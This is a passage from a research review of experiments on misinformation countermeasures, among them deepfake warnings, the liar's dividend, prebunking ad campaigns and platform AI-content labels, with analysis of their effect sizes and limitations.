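Hoes and colleagues write in their abstract that all the interventions reduced belief in false information, but in Poland only the fact-checks did so significantly. The redesigned posts caused about as much doubt as the common ones. In Hong Kong none of the interventions had a significant effect, perhaps because the sample was younger. Only 9% of participants there were 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two countries.

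The tips on spotting fake news, the posts most like the media-literacy lessons described earlier, did not significantly lower belief in true claims in any of the three countries. The trial is therefore weaker evidence against such tips than its title suggests. It also does not show that they are harmless, because each group had only about 290 people. In the much larger trial by Guess and colleagues, Facebook's tips lowered Americans' belief in mainstream headlines by 0.05 points, a drop this trial could easily have missed.

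Whether the losses outweigh the gains depends on how often people meet false claims. If doubting a true claim is as bad as believing a false one, then going by the American figures, the fact-check naming a source did more good than harm only where more than about 23% of the claims a person meets are false. For ordinary news about misinformation, the threshold is 47%. Hoes and colleagues think most people meet far fewer false claims than that, and conclude that frequent coverage of misinformation may do more harm than good.

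When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects, harmful and beneficial, had disappeared.

The paper originally declared no competing interests. The following month, Hoes and colleagues published an *Author Correction* (2024) that disclosed one researcher's commercial affiliation, as well as funding from Facebook's owner, Meta, that had previously appeared only in the acknowledgements. The correction changed no results, but the funding is relevant because Facebook has published tips of the kind the trial tested.

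Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested a warning about AI. Some of their 897 Canadian participants watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Others watched a video on using the same tools to make art, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw four genuine and four AI-generated news items and judged whether the events in them had happened.

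Watching the video about disinformation raised the odds that people would call an item fake by 16%, or about four percentage points, and the effect was about the same whether the item was genuine or fake. Viewers did not get better at telling the two apart (d′ was 0.14 for those who watched the video and 0.12 for the control group). Some viewers wrote that they no longer knew what to believe.

But the evidence for added suspicion is weak. The significant result comes from an analysis that treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. When Tulin and colleagues calculated the criterion c for each person, it was lower after the video (−0.22 against −0.07), but not significantly. The video also gave no advice on spotting fakes, so the experiment tested the effect of a warning rather than of training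 in detection.

### Trust in news and institutions

General trust has been harder to change. Hoes and colleagues also asked about trust in journalists, traditional media, social media and scientists, and most of their posts did not affect trust in any of these in any country.

Seeing two posts in a survey may not shift attitudes that people formed over years, so these results don't rule out that years of warnings slowly erode them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, found in a survey taken at a single moment that Americans who saw disinformation as a greater threat to society were less satisfied with democracy. This correlation doesn't show that the alarm caused the dissatisfaction, since people already unhappy with their political system may be quicker to believe that disinformation has corrupted it.

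### Refusing a genuine recording

Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off the squad. Video forensics experts later found no sign of manipulation, and the officer who made the arrest admitted relying on the "naked eye". *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) cites the case as an example of people rejecting real footage and tests whether warnings make such mistakes more likely.

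In one experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician, who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Half of each group also read a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Everyone then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the real recording, a difference that could be due to chance. It made people more suspicious of both videos without helping them tell the two apart.

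The second experiment used only a genuine clip from 2002, in which Mitt Romney, then a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers showed it to 1,925 people who knew Romney's party. Of those who read the warning, 34.6% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not read it. The warning also reduced, by 14.1 percentage points, the share who correctly said that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

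Putting the warning directly above the clip probably exaggerated its effect, because viewers could reasonably take it as a comment on that video, although the text did not say so. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that most people learn about deepfakes from the news, often long before they see a doubtful clip. They caution against applying their result to every kind of information about deepfakes, and suggest that training in detection might avoid the harm. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning also appeared just before the video, and it too lowered belief in a genuine confession.

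Asking people whether a video is AI-generated can make them doubt real videos, even without training. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports that untrained participants in the Utah Valley University study recognised the real videos as authentic only 50% of the time.

### The liar's dividend

Such doubt is what makes the liar's dividend possible. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a calculation. Suppose that a viewer believes a share p of recordings like this one are fake. The viewer's way of checking them catches a share s of the fakes and wrongly flags a share f of the genuine ones. By Bayes' rule, if a recording passes the check, the chance that it is fake is

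p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

This is how much room for denial a guilty person has when the recording is genuine.

The formula shows that a lesson could either reduce or increase doubt about recordings that pass inspection. At the hit and false-alarm rates from the first trial by Geissler and colleagues, a viewer who has had no lesson and thinks 5% of recordings are fake should give a recording that passes inspection a 2.4% chance of being fake. The illustrated tips lower that chance to 1.7%, because more fakes fail the inspection. If the lesson also persuades the viewer that 10% of recordings are fake, the chance rises to 3.4%. The two effects cancel out if the lesson raises the viewer's estimate to about 7%. A warning that raises the estimate without teaching any skill can only increase the chance, which leaves more room to deny real recordings.

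The calculation assumes that people reason carefully about probabilities. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested what happens in practice through five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal over an offensive or embarrassing remark by a politician no longer in office. Some then read an invented reply falsely claiming that the story was fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

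When people had read about the scandal, both replies raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Results on belief in the scandal were mixed, but in the experiment with the clearest question, 44% believed it when the politician stayed silent and about 35% when the politician claimed the story was fake.

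When people had watched the scandal on video, the replies produced a gain in only one of four comparisons. The gain was 0.14 standard deviations, for the reply that blamed opponents. That experiment took place in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when 8% of people were unaware of deepfakes, compared with 22% in February 2021. Schiff and colleagues could not tell whether the election, greater awareness or a different sample explained the gain.

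They also compared the claim of misinformation with two older responses to scandal, apologizing and plain denial. The claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, but not significantly more than a denial. Much of the dividend may therefore come from denying the story, which politicians did long before deepfakes. The claim reduced trust in the media by 0.12 standard deviations compared with an apology, probably because an apology confirms what journalists reported. It did not reduce trust compared with silence.

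Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) revisited the question of video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, each watched genuine footage of slurred speech by one of two American state legislators and read that the politician had allegedly been drunk. The politician's supposed reply was either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake.

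| Average rating (1 to 7) | Politician A, apology | Politician A, deepfake claim | Politician B, apology | Politician B, deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability | 2.97 | 4.39 | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Video technically manipulated | 4.09 | 5.21 | 3.32 | 4.12 |

Grohmann and colleagues conclude that the liar's dividend exists for video too. The politician's claim that real footage was a deepfake did make people doubt it. But the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so the gap in leadership ratings between claiming a deepfake and admitting to being drunk at work may largely reflect the harm done by the admission. The researchers estimate that belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap. Trust in the media did not change.

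Even after Politician A had apologized and admitted to what the video showed, viewers were on average undecided about whether somebody had manipulated it (4 was the midpoint of the rating scale). Some may have suspected that somebody had slowed the footage down.

A denial can also fail because people distrust the person making it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people responded in July 2023 when the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a damaging recording of him was an AI deepfake. Most public reactions were distrustful, and many people cited Ardol's reputation or called for accountability. People who reply to a politician's post are not a random sample of the public, but the Schiff experiments are also limited, because their American participants judged former politicians, some of whom they may hardly have known.

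In court, denying that a recording is real can help a defendant even if nobody believes the denial. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court could claim that somebody had cloned the voice in a recorded order. The claim could delay the case, force an expensive dispute between experts and reduce the weight judges give to the recording.

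None of these experiments combined a denial with a lesson or a warning about deepfakes. The claim that training increases the liar's dividend is therefore an inference from separate findings that warnings make people doubt real video and that denials sometimes work.

### How much doubt is warranted

Some doubt about true items is reasonable. A reader who has never heard of an event makes no mistake by rating a true headline about it "probably" instead of "certainly" accurate. Ternovski and colleagues ran their experiments in 2020, when political deepfakes were rare. Viewers fail to spot nearly half of the clips from recent video generators, so careful people should be less sure of any clip from an unknown source than they would have been in 2020. Tulin and colleagues add that scepticism may be useful in a crisis, when false reports are common, and that it can lead people to check a claim.

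Doubt is useful in this way only to people who go on to check. Cuihua Shen, a professor of communication quoted in an article by UC Davis, calls scepticism by default inefficient, since "it puts the burden on individuals to constantly question what they see". When people trusted their eyes, they could save their attention for other things. Pfänder and Altay also found that people already lean slightly towards doubting news, which suggests that most readers don't need more general suspicion.

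Defenders of training also argue that tests with too many false items exaggerate the doubt it causes. As explained earlier, the evidence for this is weak. The argument also cannot explain the Romney result, because each participant in that experiment saw only one clip, which was genuine. It doesn't settle the dispute over whether inoculation lowers the criterion either.

### Lessons that teach what is genuine

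Training might avoid this problem by showing people what to accept as well as what to reject. Hoes and colleagues designed their tips on biased news to do this, expecting that people who could recognise balanced reporting would also trust accurate claims. Instead, the tips lowered belief in true claims in both the United States and Poland, without significantly lowering belief in false ones. Telling readers that misinformation is rare did not preserve belief in true claims either, but this was a weak test because more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the point of the posts. Tulin and colleagues describe a newer group of "trust-enhancing" interventions, which reassure people that most news is reliable or improve the reporting itself.

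Specific instruction looks more promising than general advice. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (2025), Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu randomly assigned people to read tips on spotting AI-generated images, general media-literacy tips or no tips. They found that the specific tips improved discernment.

Examples of genuine material may help too. In the portrait trial by Chen and colleagues, people who started out well lost the most accuracy on real faces when their lesson showed only errors. Kamali and colleagues included some real photographs in their lesson for analysts, and they present their result as an exception to earlier training that made people doubt real images. The corrected figures show no sign of a loss on real images, and the small gain could easily be chance.

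Training improved judgements of genuine items most clearly in two cases. The Southampton programme on AI faces made people less likely to mistake real faces for AI-generated ones, and Pennycook and colleagues raised belief in true headlines by pairing inoculation with an accuracy prompt. Neither used genuine video of a politician, so neither shows whether training can help voters accept a real recording that the politician denies.

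## Reaching millions of people through online campaigns

Anyone can run a short inoculation video as an ad on YouTube or Instagram, so campaigns can reach people who would never sign up for a course. The video protects them only if they watch enough of it, understand the lesson, remember it and apply it when they see something false. Campaigns lose people at every step, and researchers have measured the early steps far better than the later ones.

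Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped to make or fund three of the best-documented campaigns. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, ran two videos as YouTube advertisements in the United States, one about emotional language and one about false dichotomies. Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Google, Jigsaw and the non-profit Moonshot ran the largest campaign so far, which reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Its videos covered scapegoating, discrediting opponents through personal attacks, and misleading people by leaving out context. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a February 2025 campaign that showed 375,597 British Instagram users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video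 about emotional manipulation. The video used an invented headline linking yoga to cancer as its example.

None of these campaigns taught people to recognise synthetic media. The video on decontextualisation comes closest, because a photograph of a peaceful march under a headline about a violent protest misleads in much the same way as a generated picture.

### How many people watch

The YouTube advertisements reached about 5.4 million people over 15 days, and 967,347 of them (18%) watched for at least 30 seconds. On Instagram, 45,285 people (12%) watched at least half of the 19-second video. Of its 472,612 plays, about 41,000 lasted at least 15 seconds and only 128 ran to the end.

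Small changes in design affected how much of the video people watched. In pilot tests on Instagram, 14% of plays of the original video reached the halfway point, compared with 9% for a less polished version and 5% for a simplified one.

The advertisements were cheap. The Instagram campaign cost roughly $7,300 for about 889,000 showings, at $8.25 per thousand, or 16 cents for each person who watched half the video. YouTube charged about 5 cents for each 30-second view, or about $48,000 in all.

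### What viewers can recognise afterwards

YouTube let the researchers ask each person only one question. A random 30% of those who had watched for 30 seconds saw it within 24 hours of the video, typically after about 18 hours. They read a headline, such as one claiming that caffeine either keeps people awake for four hours or has no effect, and picked the technique it used from four options. In total, 11,432 viewers answered, as did 11,200 similar people who had not seen the videos.

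Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often on average. The YouTube paper reports the difference as h, a measure of the gap between two percentages. The average h was 0.09, which is at most 4.5 percentage points and just short of the 0.10 that Roozenbeek and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The Instagram paper describes the gain as 5% to 10%, but only the best result among the six headlines, an h of 0.21, could amount to about 10 points.

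The Instagram gain looks much larger. Users saw one invented headline and chose between two answers, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma". Of the 403 people who answered after watching the video, 59.6% chose correctly, compared with 38.2% of the 403 in the control group.

The comparison is weak, though, because the groups differed in more than the video. Instagram's advertising system does not allow true randomisation, so van der Linden and colleagues used birth months, reserving people born in April, July and October for the control group. That would have been a reasonable substitute if they had compared everyone in the two sets of months. Instead, they questioned only the treated people who had watched at least half of the video, while the control group included people who would have skipped it. People who watch that much of an advertisement about manipulation may already know more about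 the subject. The treated group was also more likely to respond, answering the question 0.85% of the times it was shown, against 0.34% in the control group.

The question is also a problem. Guessing would give 50%, so untrained users did worse than chance and trained users beat it by less than ten points. A viewer who remembered only that the video was about frightening headlines could have picked "fearmongering" without understanding the technique. There was also no calm headline for comparison.

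Even if the video caused the whole difference, the gain across everyone who saw the advertisement would be much smaller. Suppose that the 45,285 people who watched half the video all gained 21.3 percentage points and the other 330,000 gained nothing:

45,285 ÷ 375,597 × 21.3 = 2.6 percentage points

The paper's confidence interval for the gain, 14.6 to 28.0 points, gives a range of 1.8 to 3.4. Assuming that skippers gained nothing may slightly understate the effect, but assuming that the 1% or so who answered were typical of everyone who watched probably overstates it. The table applies the same calculation to YouTube.

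| | YouTube | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who were shown the video | About 5.4 million | 375,597 |
| People who watched enough to count | 967,347 (18%) | 45,285 (12%) |
| Viewers who answered the question | 11,432 | 403 |
| Gain among those viewers | At most 4.5 points | 21.3 points |
| Gain averaged over everyone shown the video | At most 0.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Cost per extra person able to name the technique | At least $1.10 | About $0.76 |

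Advertising is cheaper than the Bihar school course, which cost $4.84 per student, but it only teaches people to name one technique and does not make them better at telling true claims from false ones.

### Reach and effect in the EU campaign

Google ran YouTube's standard advertising surveys on the videos for the European elections and found an average improvement of 1.53%. If that means percentage points and applies to all 120 million people, about 1.8 million more people could recognise a technique, which is why even tiny effects can interest campaigners. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, say the figure is equivalent to about 9% in a laboratory. The smaller figure is the relevant one because the campaign's viewers were not in a laboratory.

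The evidence on what viewers learn from the videos comes from a different group of people. About three months after the elections, the researchers ran 13 surveys in 12 countries with 19,735 participants aged 45 or over. Each person watched either one of the campaign's videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, then judged a mix of manipulative and ordinary items. Some participants in France, Germany and Italy saw 20-second versions instead of the usual 50-second ones.

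| Outcome, in standard deviations | 50-second videos | 20-second videos |
|---|---|---|
| Rating manipulative items as more manipulative than ordinary ones | 0.08 to 0.12 better | 0.03 to 0.09 better (two of three may be chance) |
| Naming the technique, or its absence, correctly | 0.20 to 0.38 better | 0.14 to 0.36 better |
| Recognising that an ordinary item uses no technique | 0.13 to 0.20 worse | 0.09 to 0.24 worse |

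The last row matters for the YouTube and Instagram results because those tests contained only manipulative headlines. All six versions of the videos made people more likely to see a technique where there was none. Biddlestone and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar wrong answers, such as "appeal to conflict", confused people. That may be part of the explanation, since participants did not rate the ordinary items as more manipulative.

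Survey participants also paid more attention than an advertiser can expect from viewers, because the researchers removed everyone who failed an attention check, nearly three in ten on average. However, Biddlestone and colleagues note that the same videos worked better in a Hungarian study of all ages, so these results may understate the effect on younger viewers. The effects varied between countries. People improved on both of the first two outcomes in the table only in Germany and Hungary, and the video on decontextualisation made Flemish-speaking Belgians worse at naming its technique.

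### What people remember

When Instagram asked the same kind of question five months later, 66.4% of the treated group and 44.0% of the control group answered correctly. The gap had not shrunk. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest the effect lasted because a single technique is easy to remember, but they note that more interested viewers may have been more likely to respond the second time.

A gap that stays the same for five months is surprising for a 19-second video. Capewell and colleagues found almost no effect after 48 hours when people did not take a test straight after watching, and few Instagram users can have taken one. A steady gap is what one would expect if much of it came from comparing people who chose to watch with everybody else, because differences that existed before the campaign would not fade as learning does.

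In the European surveys, 3% of those who watched a campaign video said they remembered seeing it, or another from the same campaign, in the previous three months, and another 5% were unsure. The figure was low partly because the paid campaign ran in only five of the 12 countries. People who remembered the videos were more confident that they could detect manipulation than those who had not seen them, but were generally worse at it. People who say they remember a video may also answer other questions less carefully, so this result does not show that the videos harmed them.

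### From recognition to sharing

A person can name a manipulation technique when a researcher asks and still share a post that uses it. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. Participants scrolled through an imitation social media feed and could like or share posts. Partway through, they had to watch either the emotional-language video from the YouTube study or an unrelated one. The four experiments, with about 950 people each, varied the posts shown after the video.

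The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts (by 0.16 standard deviations) only when all the other posts in the feed were neutral. The researchers had written both kinds of post. When the feed also included other manipulation techniques, such as personal attacks, the effect on sharing disappeared. The video also had no reliable effect in two experiments with real tweets, but those are a less fair test because the researchers selected the tweets for emotional language, which is not always manipulative. The result with mixed techniques is a more serious problem for campaigns, since real feeds are at least as varied. An advertisement would also face harder conditions, because participants could not skip the video and saw the posts immediately afterward.

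*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result. In the experiment, 2,430 British adults saw 30 real posts, half of them misinformation, in a simulation resembling Facebook. One group first read a checklist on a post's source, purpose, accuracy, relevance and format, and chose the three points that mattered most to them. That group liked or loved misinformation about half as often as the control group. The researchers call this exercise inoculation because it includes a warning, though it looks more like the CRAAP test than *Bad News*.

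They also liked legitimate posts 15% less often and reacted to them with any emoji 21% less often. If people normally liked both kinds of post equally often, the checklist would prevent more likes on false posts than on true ones only if false posts made up more than about 23% of the feed. The layout may also help explain why these results differ from Wang and colleagues'. McPhedran and colleagues showed one post per screen and told everyone at the start that some might be misinformation. Wang and colleagues argue that seeing one post at a time prompts people to apply a lesson they would not think of while scrolling.

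Only a test on a real platform can show whether people share less misinformation after seeing an advertisement. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) attempted such a test in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, with two campaigns on Twitter (now X) that cost $15,563. They listed 967,640 followers of accounts that had posted misinformation and paid Twitter to show half of them a 30-second inoculation video about emotional manipulation and the other half a video about how children learn.

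The researchers found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the first campaign, 0.47% of tweets with links led to unreliable sites in both groups. But for privacy reasons Twitter aimed the advertisements at only about 30% of the people on the list and filled the rest of the audience with similar users. Only about a quarter of the intended audience saw a video, so at most 7.5% of the people whose tweets the researchers analysed had seen one, and nobody knew which. An effect on those people would look about 13 times smaller in the results, so the study cannot show that the video failed to change behaviour.

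The study shows how easily retweet data can mislead. When the researchers compared retweets over periods ranging from an hour to the whole study, some periods showed a rise in a given emotion, some a fall and some no change, so a team that reported only one period could have claimed success.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also explain why any effect on sharing is likely to be small. For the training to prevent a share, the viewer must be someone who shares misinformation, which few people do, and must do so by mistake rather than out of party loyalty or habit. The viewer must also be open to the lesson and take it in. A false post must then appear before the lesson fades, and it must be one that the viewer would otherwise have shared. If half of people met each of these six conditions, only one in 64 would meet them all, and the real proportions for the first two are probably much lower.

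Other kinds of messages have changed sharing on Twitter. In a field study cited in the American Psychological Association consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues, a single accuracy prompt improved the quality of the news sources people shared over the next 24 hours. In a study by Lees and colleagues, described by Roozenbeek and colleagues, people who took a quiz on spotting online trolls retweeted less for a week, but the drop covered all kinds of content.

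### Whom campaigns miss

Campaigns most obviously miss the roughly four in five people who skip the advertisement. They also miss people outside their target audience. The YouTube campaign targeted only English-speaking adults who had recently watched a political or news video, and the Instagram campaign targeted people under 35. Meta, which owns Instagram, also uses an algorithm that favours users likely to respond to an advertisement, so advertisements there tend to reach people who are already receptive.

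The evidence is mixed on which viewers learn less. In the European surveys, the scapegoating video helped people name the technique only if they had at least a moderate level of education, and the video on discrediting opponents helped only the better educated and the more politically tolerant. Biddlestone and colleagues worry that campaigns could widen the gap between people who already judge information well and people who do not. But they tested 14 characteristics of people and countries against six videos and several outcomes, so chance alone would produce some such patterns. The YouTube researchers found no consistent differences by education, politics or reasoning style in their laboratory experiments on 6,464 Americans. McPhedran and colleagues found that their checklist worked about as well for people who tend to go with their first answer as for more reflective people.

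Platforms hold much of the information that could settle the question, including who skipped an advertisement and what they watched or shared next. YouTube does not publish these records, and the consensus statement urges policymakers to demand that social media companies share their data with researchers.

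## Warnings, labels and crowd-written notes on platforms

Platforms can attach a notice to the fake itself, which would help even people who skip an inoculation advertisement. For that to work, somebody has to identify the post as fake, the notice has to appear before most people have seen the post, and viewers have to draw the right conclusion from the notice.

### How a post gets a label

The simplest way to label synthetic media is to ask the uploader. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes how TikTok and YouTube let people declare, when uploading, that an item contains synthetic or heavily altered material. People who want to deceive have no reason to declare it, and honest people can forget. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) gives the example of an AI-generated street interview on Instagram whose description called it satire and included the hashtag "#ai". It had no AI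 label, although Meta's rules required one.

Platforms also look for signs of AI themselves. Meta adds its "AI info" label when it finds certain signals in a file, such as a provenance record, but some generators don't add these signals and editing can remove them. Platforms can also run software designed to recognise AI-generated material from the picture alone. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested such software on images posted on X and found that it became less accurate as generators improved.

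Platforms can label too much as well as too little. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels, Meta hurriedly changed the wording of its "Made with AI" label after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images.

When users report a post, they are only asking someone else to look at it. Professional fact-checkers can investigate a claim thoroughly, but there are far too few of them for the number of posts. Crowd-written notes rely on volunteers, who have to notice the post, write a note and agree on it.

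Declarations and detection can establish only that AI made an item, while fact-checkers and note writers can judge whether it misleads. Platforms therefore have two kinds of label, one for how an item was made ("AI-generated") and one for the harm it may do ("false" or "misleading").

### How much AI content platforms label

In October 2025 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material made with their own AI tools.

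Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, from March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

Whether platforms labelled an item depended heavily on which tool had made it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), a summary by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta did not seem to be adding provenance records to images from its own AI website.

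These figures probably overstate how often platforms label deceptive fakes. The auditor used tools from companies that have promised to mark their output, but a deceiver can choose a tool that leaves no mark. The audits also tested only synthetic items, so they don't measure how often platforms put AI labels on genuine photographs.

Some governments now require labels. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan note in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* that China has required both visible and hidden labels on all AI-generated content since September 2025, with penalties for removing labels or mislabelling human work.

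### "AI-generated" against "misleading"

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of label in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Some saw no label, and others saw one of several labels in a small banner below the image. All participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

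The table shows how much each label lowered belief, in standard deviations. The second experiment's figures for single-message labels were calculated from the published averages.

| Label | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Manipulated | −0.27 | – |
| False | −0.23 | – |
| Altered | – | −0.17 |
| Misleading | – | −0.21 |
| Misleading and AI-generated | – | −0.34 |
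| Misleading and altered | – | −0.28 |

In the first experiment, "AI-generated" seemed to be the weaker label, although only its gap with "manipulated" was statistically significant. In the second, it lowered belief about as much as "misleading" did. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found almost no difference between the two labels among 877 German Instagram users, with reductions of 0.27 for "AI-generated" and 0.28 for "misleading". Viewers seem to treat either label as a general reason for caution.

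The wording may matter more for sharing. "AI-generated" lowered people's stated willingness to share by only 0.04 and 0.07 in the two experiments, and either drop could be due to chance. The other three labels in the first experiment clearly reduced sharing, but the differences were smaller in the second experiment. The confidence intervals for "AI-generated" include a drop of 0.15 or slightly more, so the label may reduce sharing somewhat.

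Labels on real platforms are probably less effective than the ones tested. Some participants said they had not noticed the label at first, even when shown a single post. Platforms often make labels even harder to see. According to Gulf News' *An AI wrote this (sort of)*, Meta shows "AI info" beneath the user's name on fully AI-generated posts but puts it in a menu on posts only enhanced with AI. YouTube puts its notice in the video description, or on the player if the topic is sensitive.

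A label can also successfully tell readers who wrote a message without making the message less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* tested this by showing 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy.

Some participants in the 2025 experiment read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about its author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups, perhaps because an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it.

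### True posts made with AI

Every image in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was misleading, so any doubt the labels caused was justified. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain both true and false headlines, some written by journalists and some by ChatGPT.

In the first of two studies, putting an AI label on headlines lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 0.17 points on a six-point scale. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and for human-written headlines that the researchers deliberately mislabelled. Labelling false headlines "false" lowered their ratings by 0.56 points, more than three times as much.

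The second study suggests a reason. The label had no significant effect on participants who learned that "AI-generated" meant either that AI had polished a journalist's article or that it had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings when participants learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about as much when they got no explanation. People apparently assume the most extreme meaning, so a platform that explained its label could avoid some of the harm.

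*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested images in the same way.

In that survey, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged whether the claims in 24 posts were true. The posts paired true and false claims with both genuine and AI-generated images. Only some participants saw AI labels.

With labels, people rejected more of the claims illustrated by AI images, whether true or false, and believed more of the false claims illustrated by genuine photographs. They were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels (d′ = 0.41) than without (d′ = 0.47), a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Participants seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. Even so, 76% of those who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms.

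Other experiments disagree about how much labels affect judgements of truth. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found that labels lowered belief in political posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. *It Works When It Works* found that labels on political images changed people's beliefs about who or what had made the images, but not about whether they were truthful. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes a study of science posts in which the label made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less so. No experiment in this group shows that an AI label helps people tell true claims from false ones, which is unsurprising because the label carries no information about truth.

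### Posts without a label

If some AI images carry labels, viewers may assume that the rest are genuine, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment to measure it. Participants saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with genuine photographs and six with AI-generated or altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label. Everyone rated whether the event in each image had really happened.

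On a scale from 0 to 1, labelling an image lowered its rating by about 0.09. People who saw labels also rated the unlabelled images about 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations) higher than people who saw no labels. The increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, though the increase for AI images could be due to chance. This side effect may be partly useful, because it makes people more willing to accept real photographs.

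These figures give a rough estimate of the share of AI images a platform has to label before labelling lowers belief in AI images overall. If labels cut belief in labelled images by 0.09 and raise belief in unlabelled AI images by 0.019, the platform has to label more than about 17% of AI images. If the rise is only 0.011, the threshold is about 11%. Instagram labelled 14% in the March audit, so the two effects might roughly cancel out there. But the rise would probably be smaller on Instagram, because users would see fewer labels than the participants did.

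Experiments with 11,044 participants found that labelling only some content made unlabelled content seem more authentic, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of this effect.

Altay and Gilardi found no such change for unlabelled headlines. A missing label may influence people more on a picture than on text, but nobody has compared the two directly.

### Warnings that a deepfake is present

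A platform that can't tell which clips are fake could still warn viewers that some are. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested whether such a warning helps people find the fake. They showed 1,080 British adults five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine clips. The other two saw four genuine clips and a high-quality deepfake. The researchers first told one of these two groups what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake.

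Without a warning, 32.9% of people who watched the deepfake reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of people who watched only genuine clips, so the deepfake raised no extra suspicion. In the warned group, 21.6% picked only the deepfake, while 45% picked more than one video and so wrongly flagged at least one genuine clip.

The 21.6% figure understates how well viewers did. A person who judged each clip correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only 11.6% of the time. Among people who chose a single video, 39.3% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Picking several videos was also a reasonable response to a warning that "at least one" was fake. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning increased general scepticism, but they did not ask the unwarned groups to pick out deepfakes, so the 45% has no comparison figure.

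The experiment shows that most people can't find the fake when a warning doesn't identify it. A label on the clip does identify it, but viewers have to trust whoever attached the label. Even when they do, the clip still has some influence on them, as Clark and Lewandowsky found with the fake confession.

### How a crowd-written note appears

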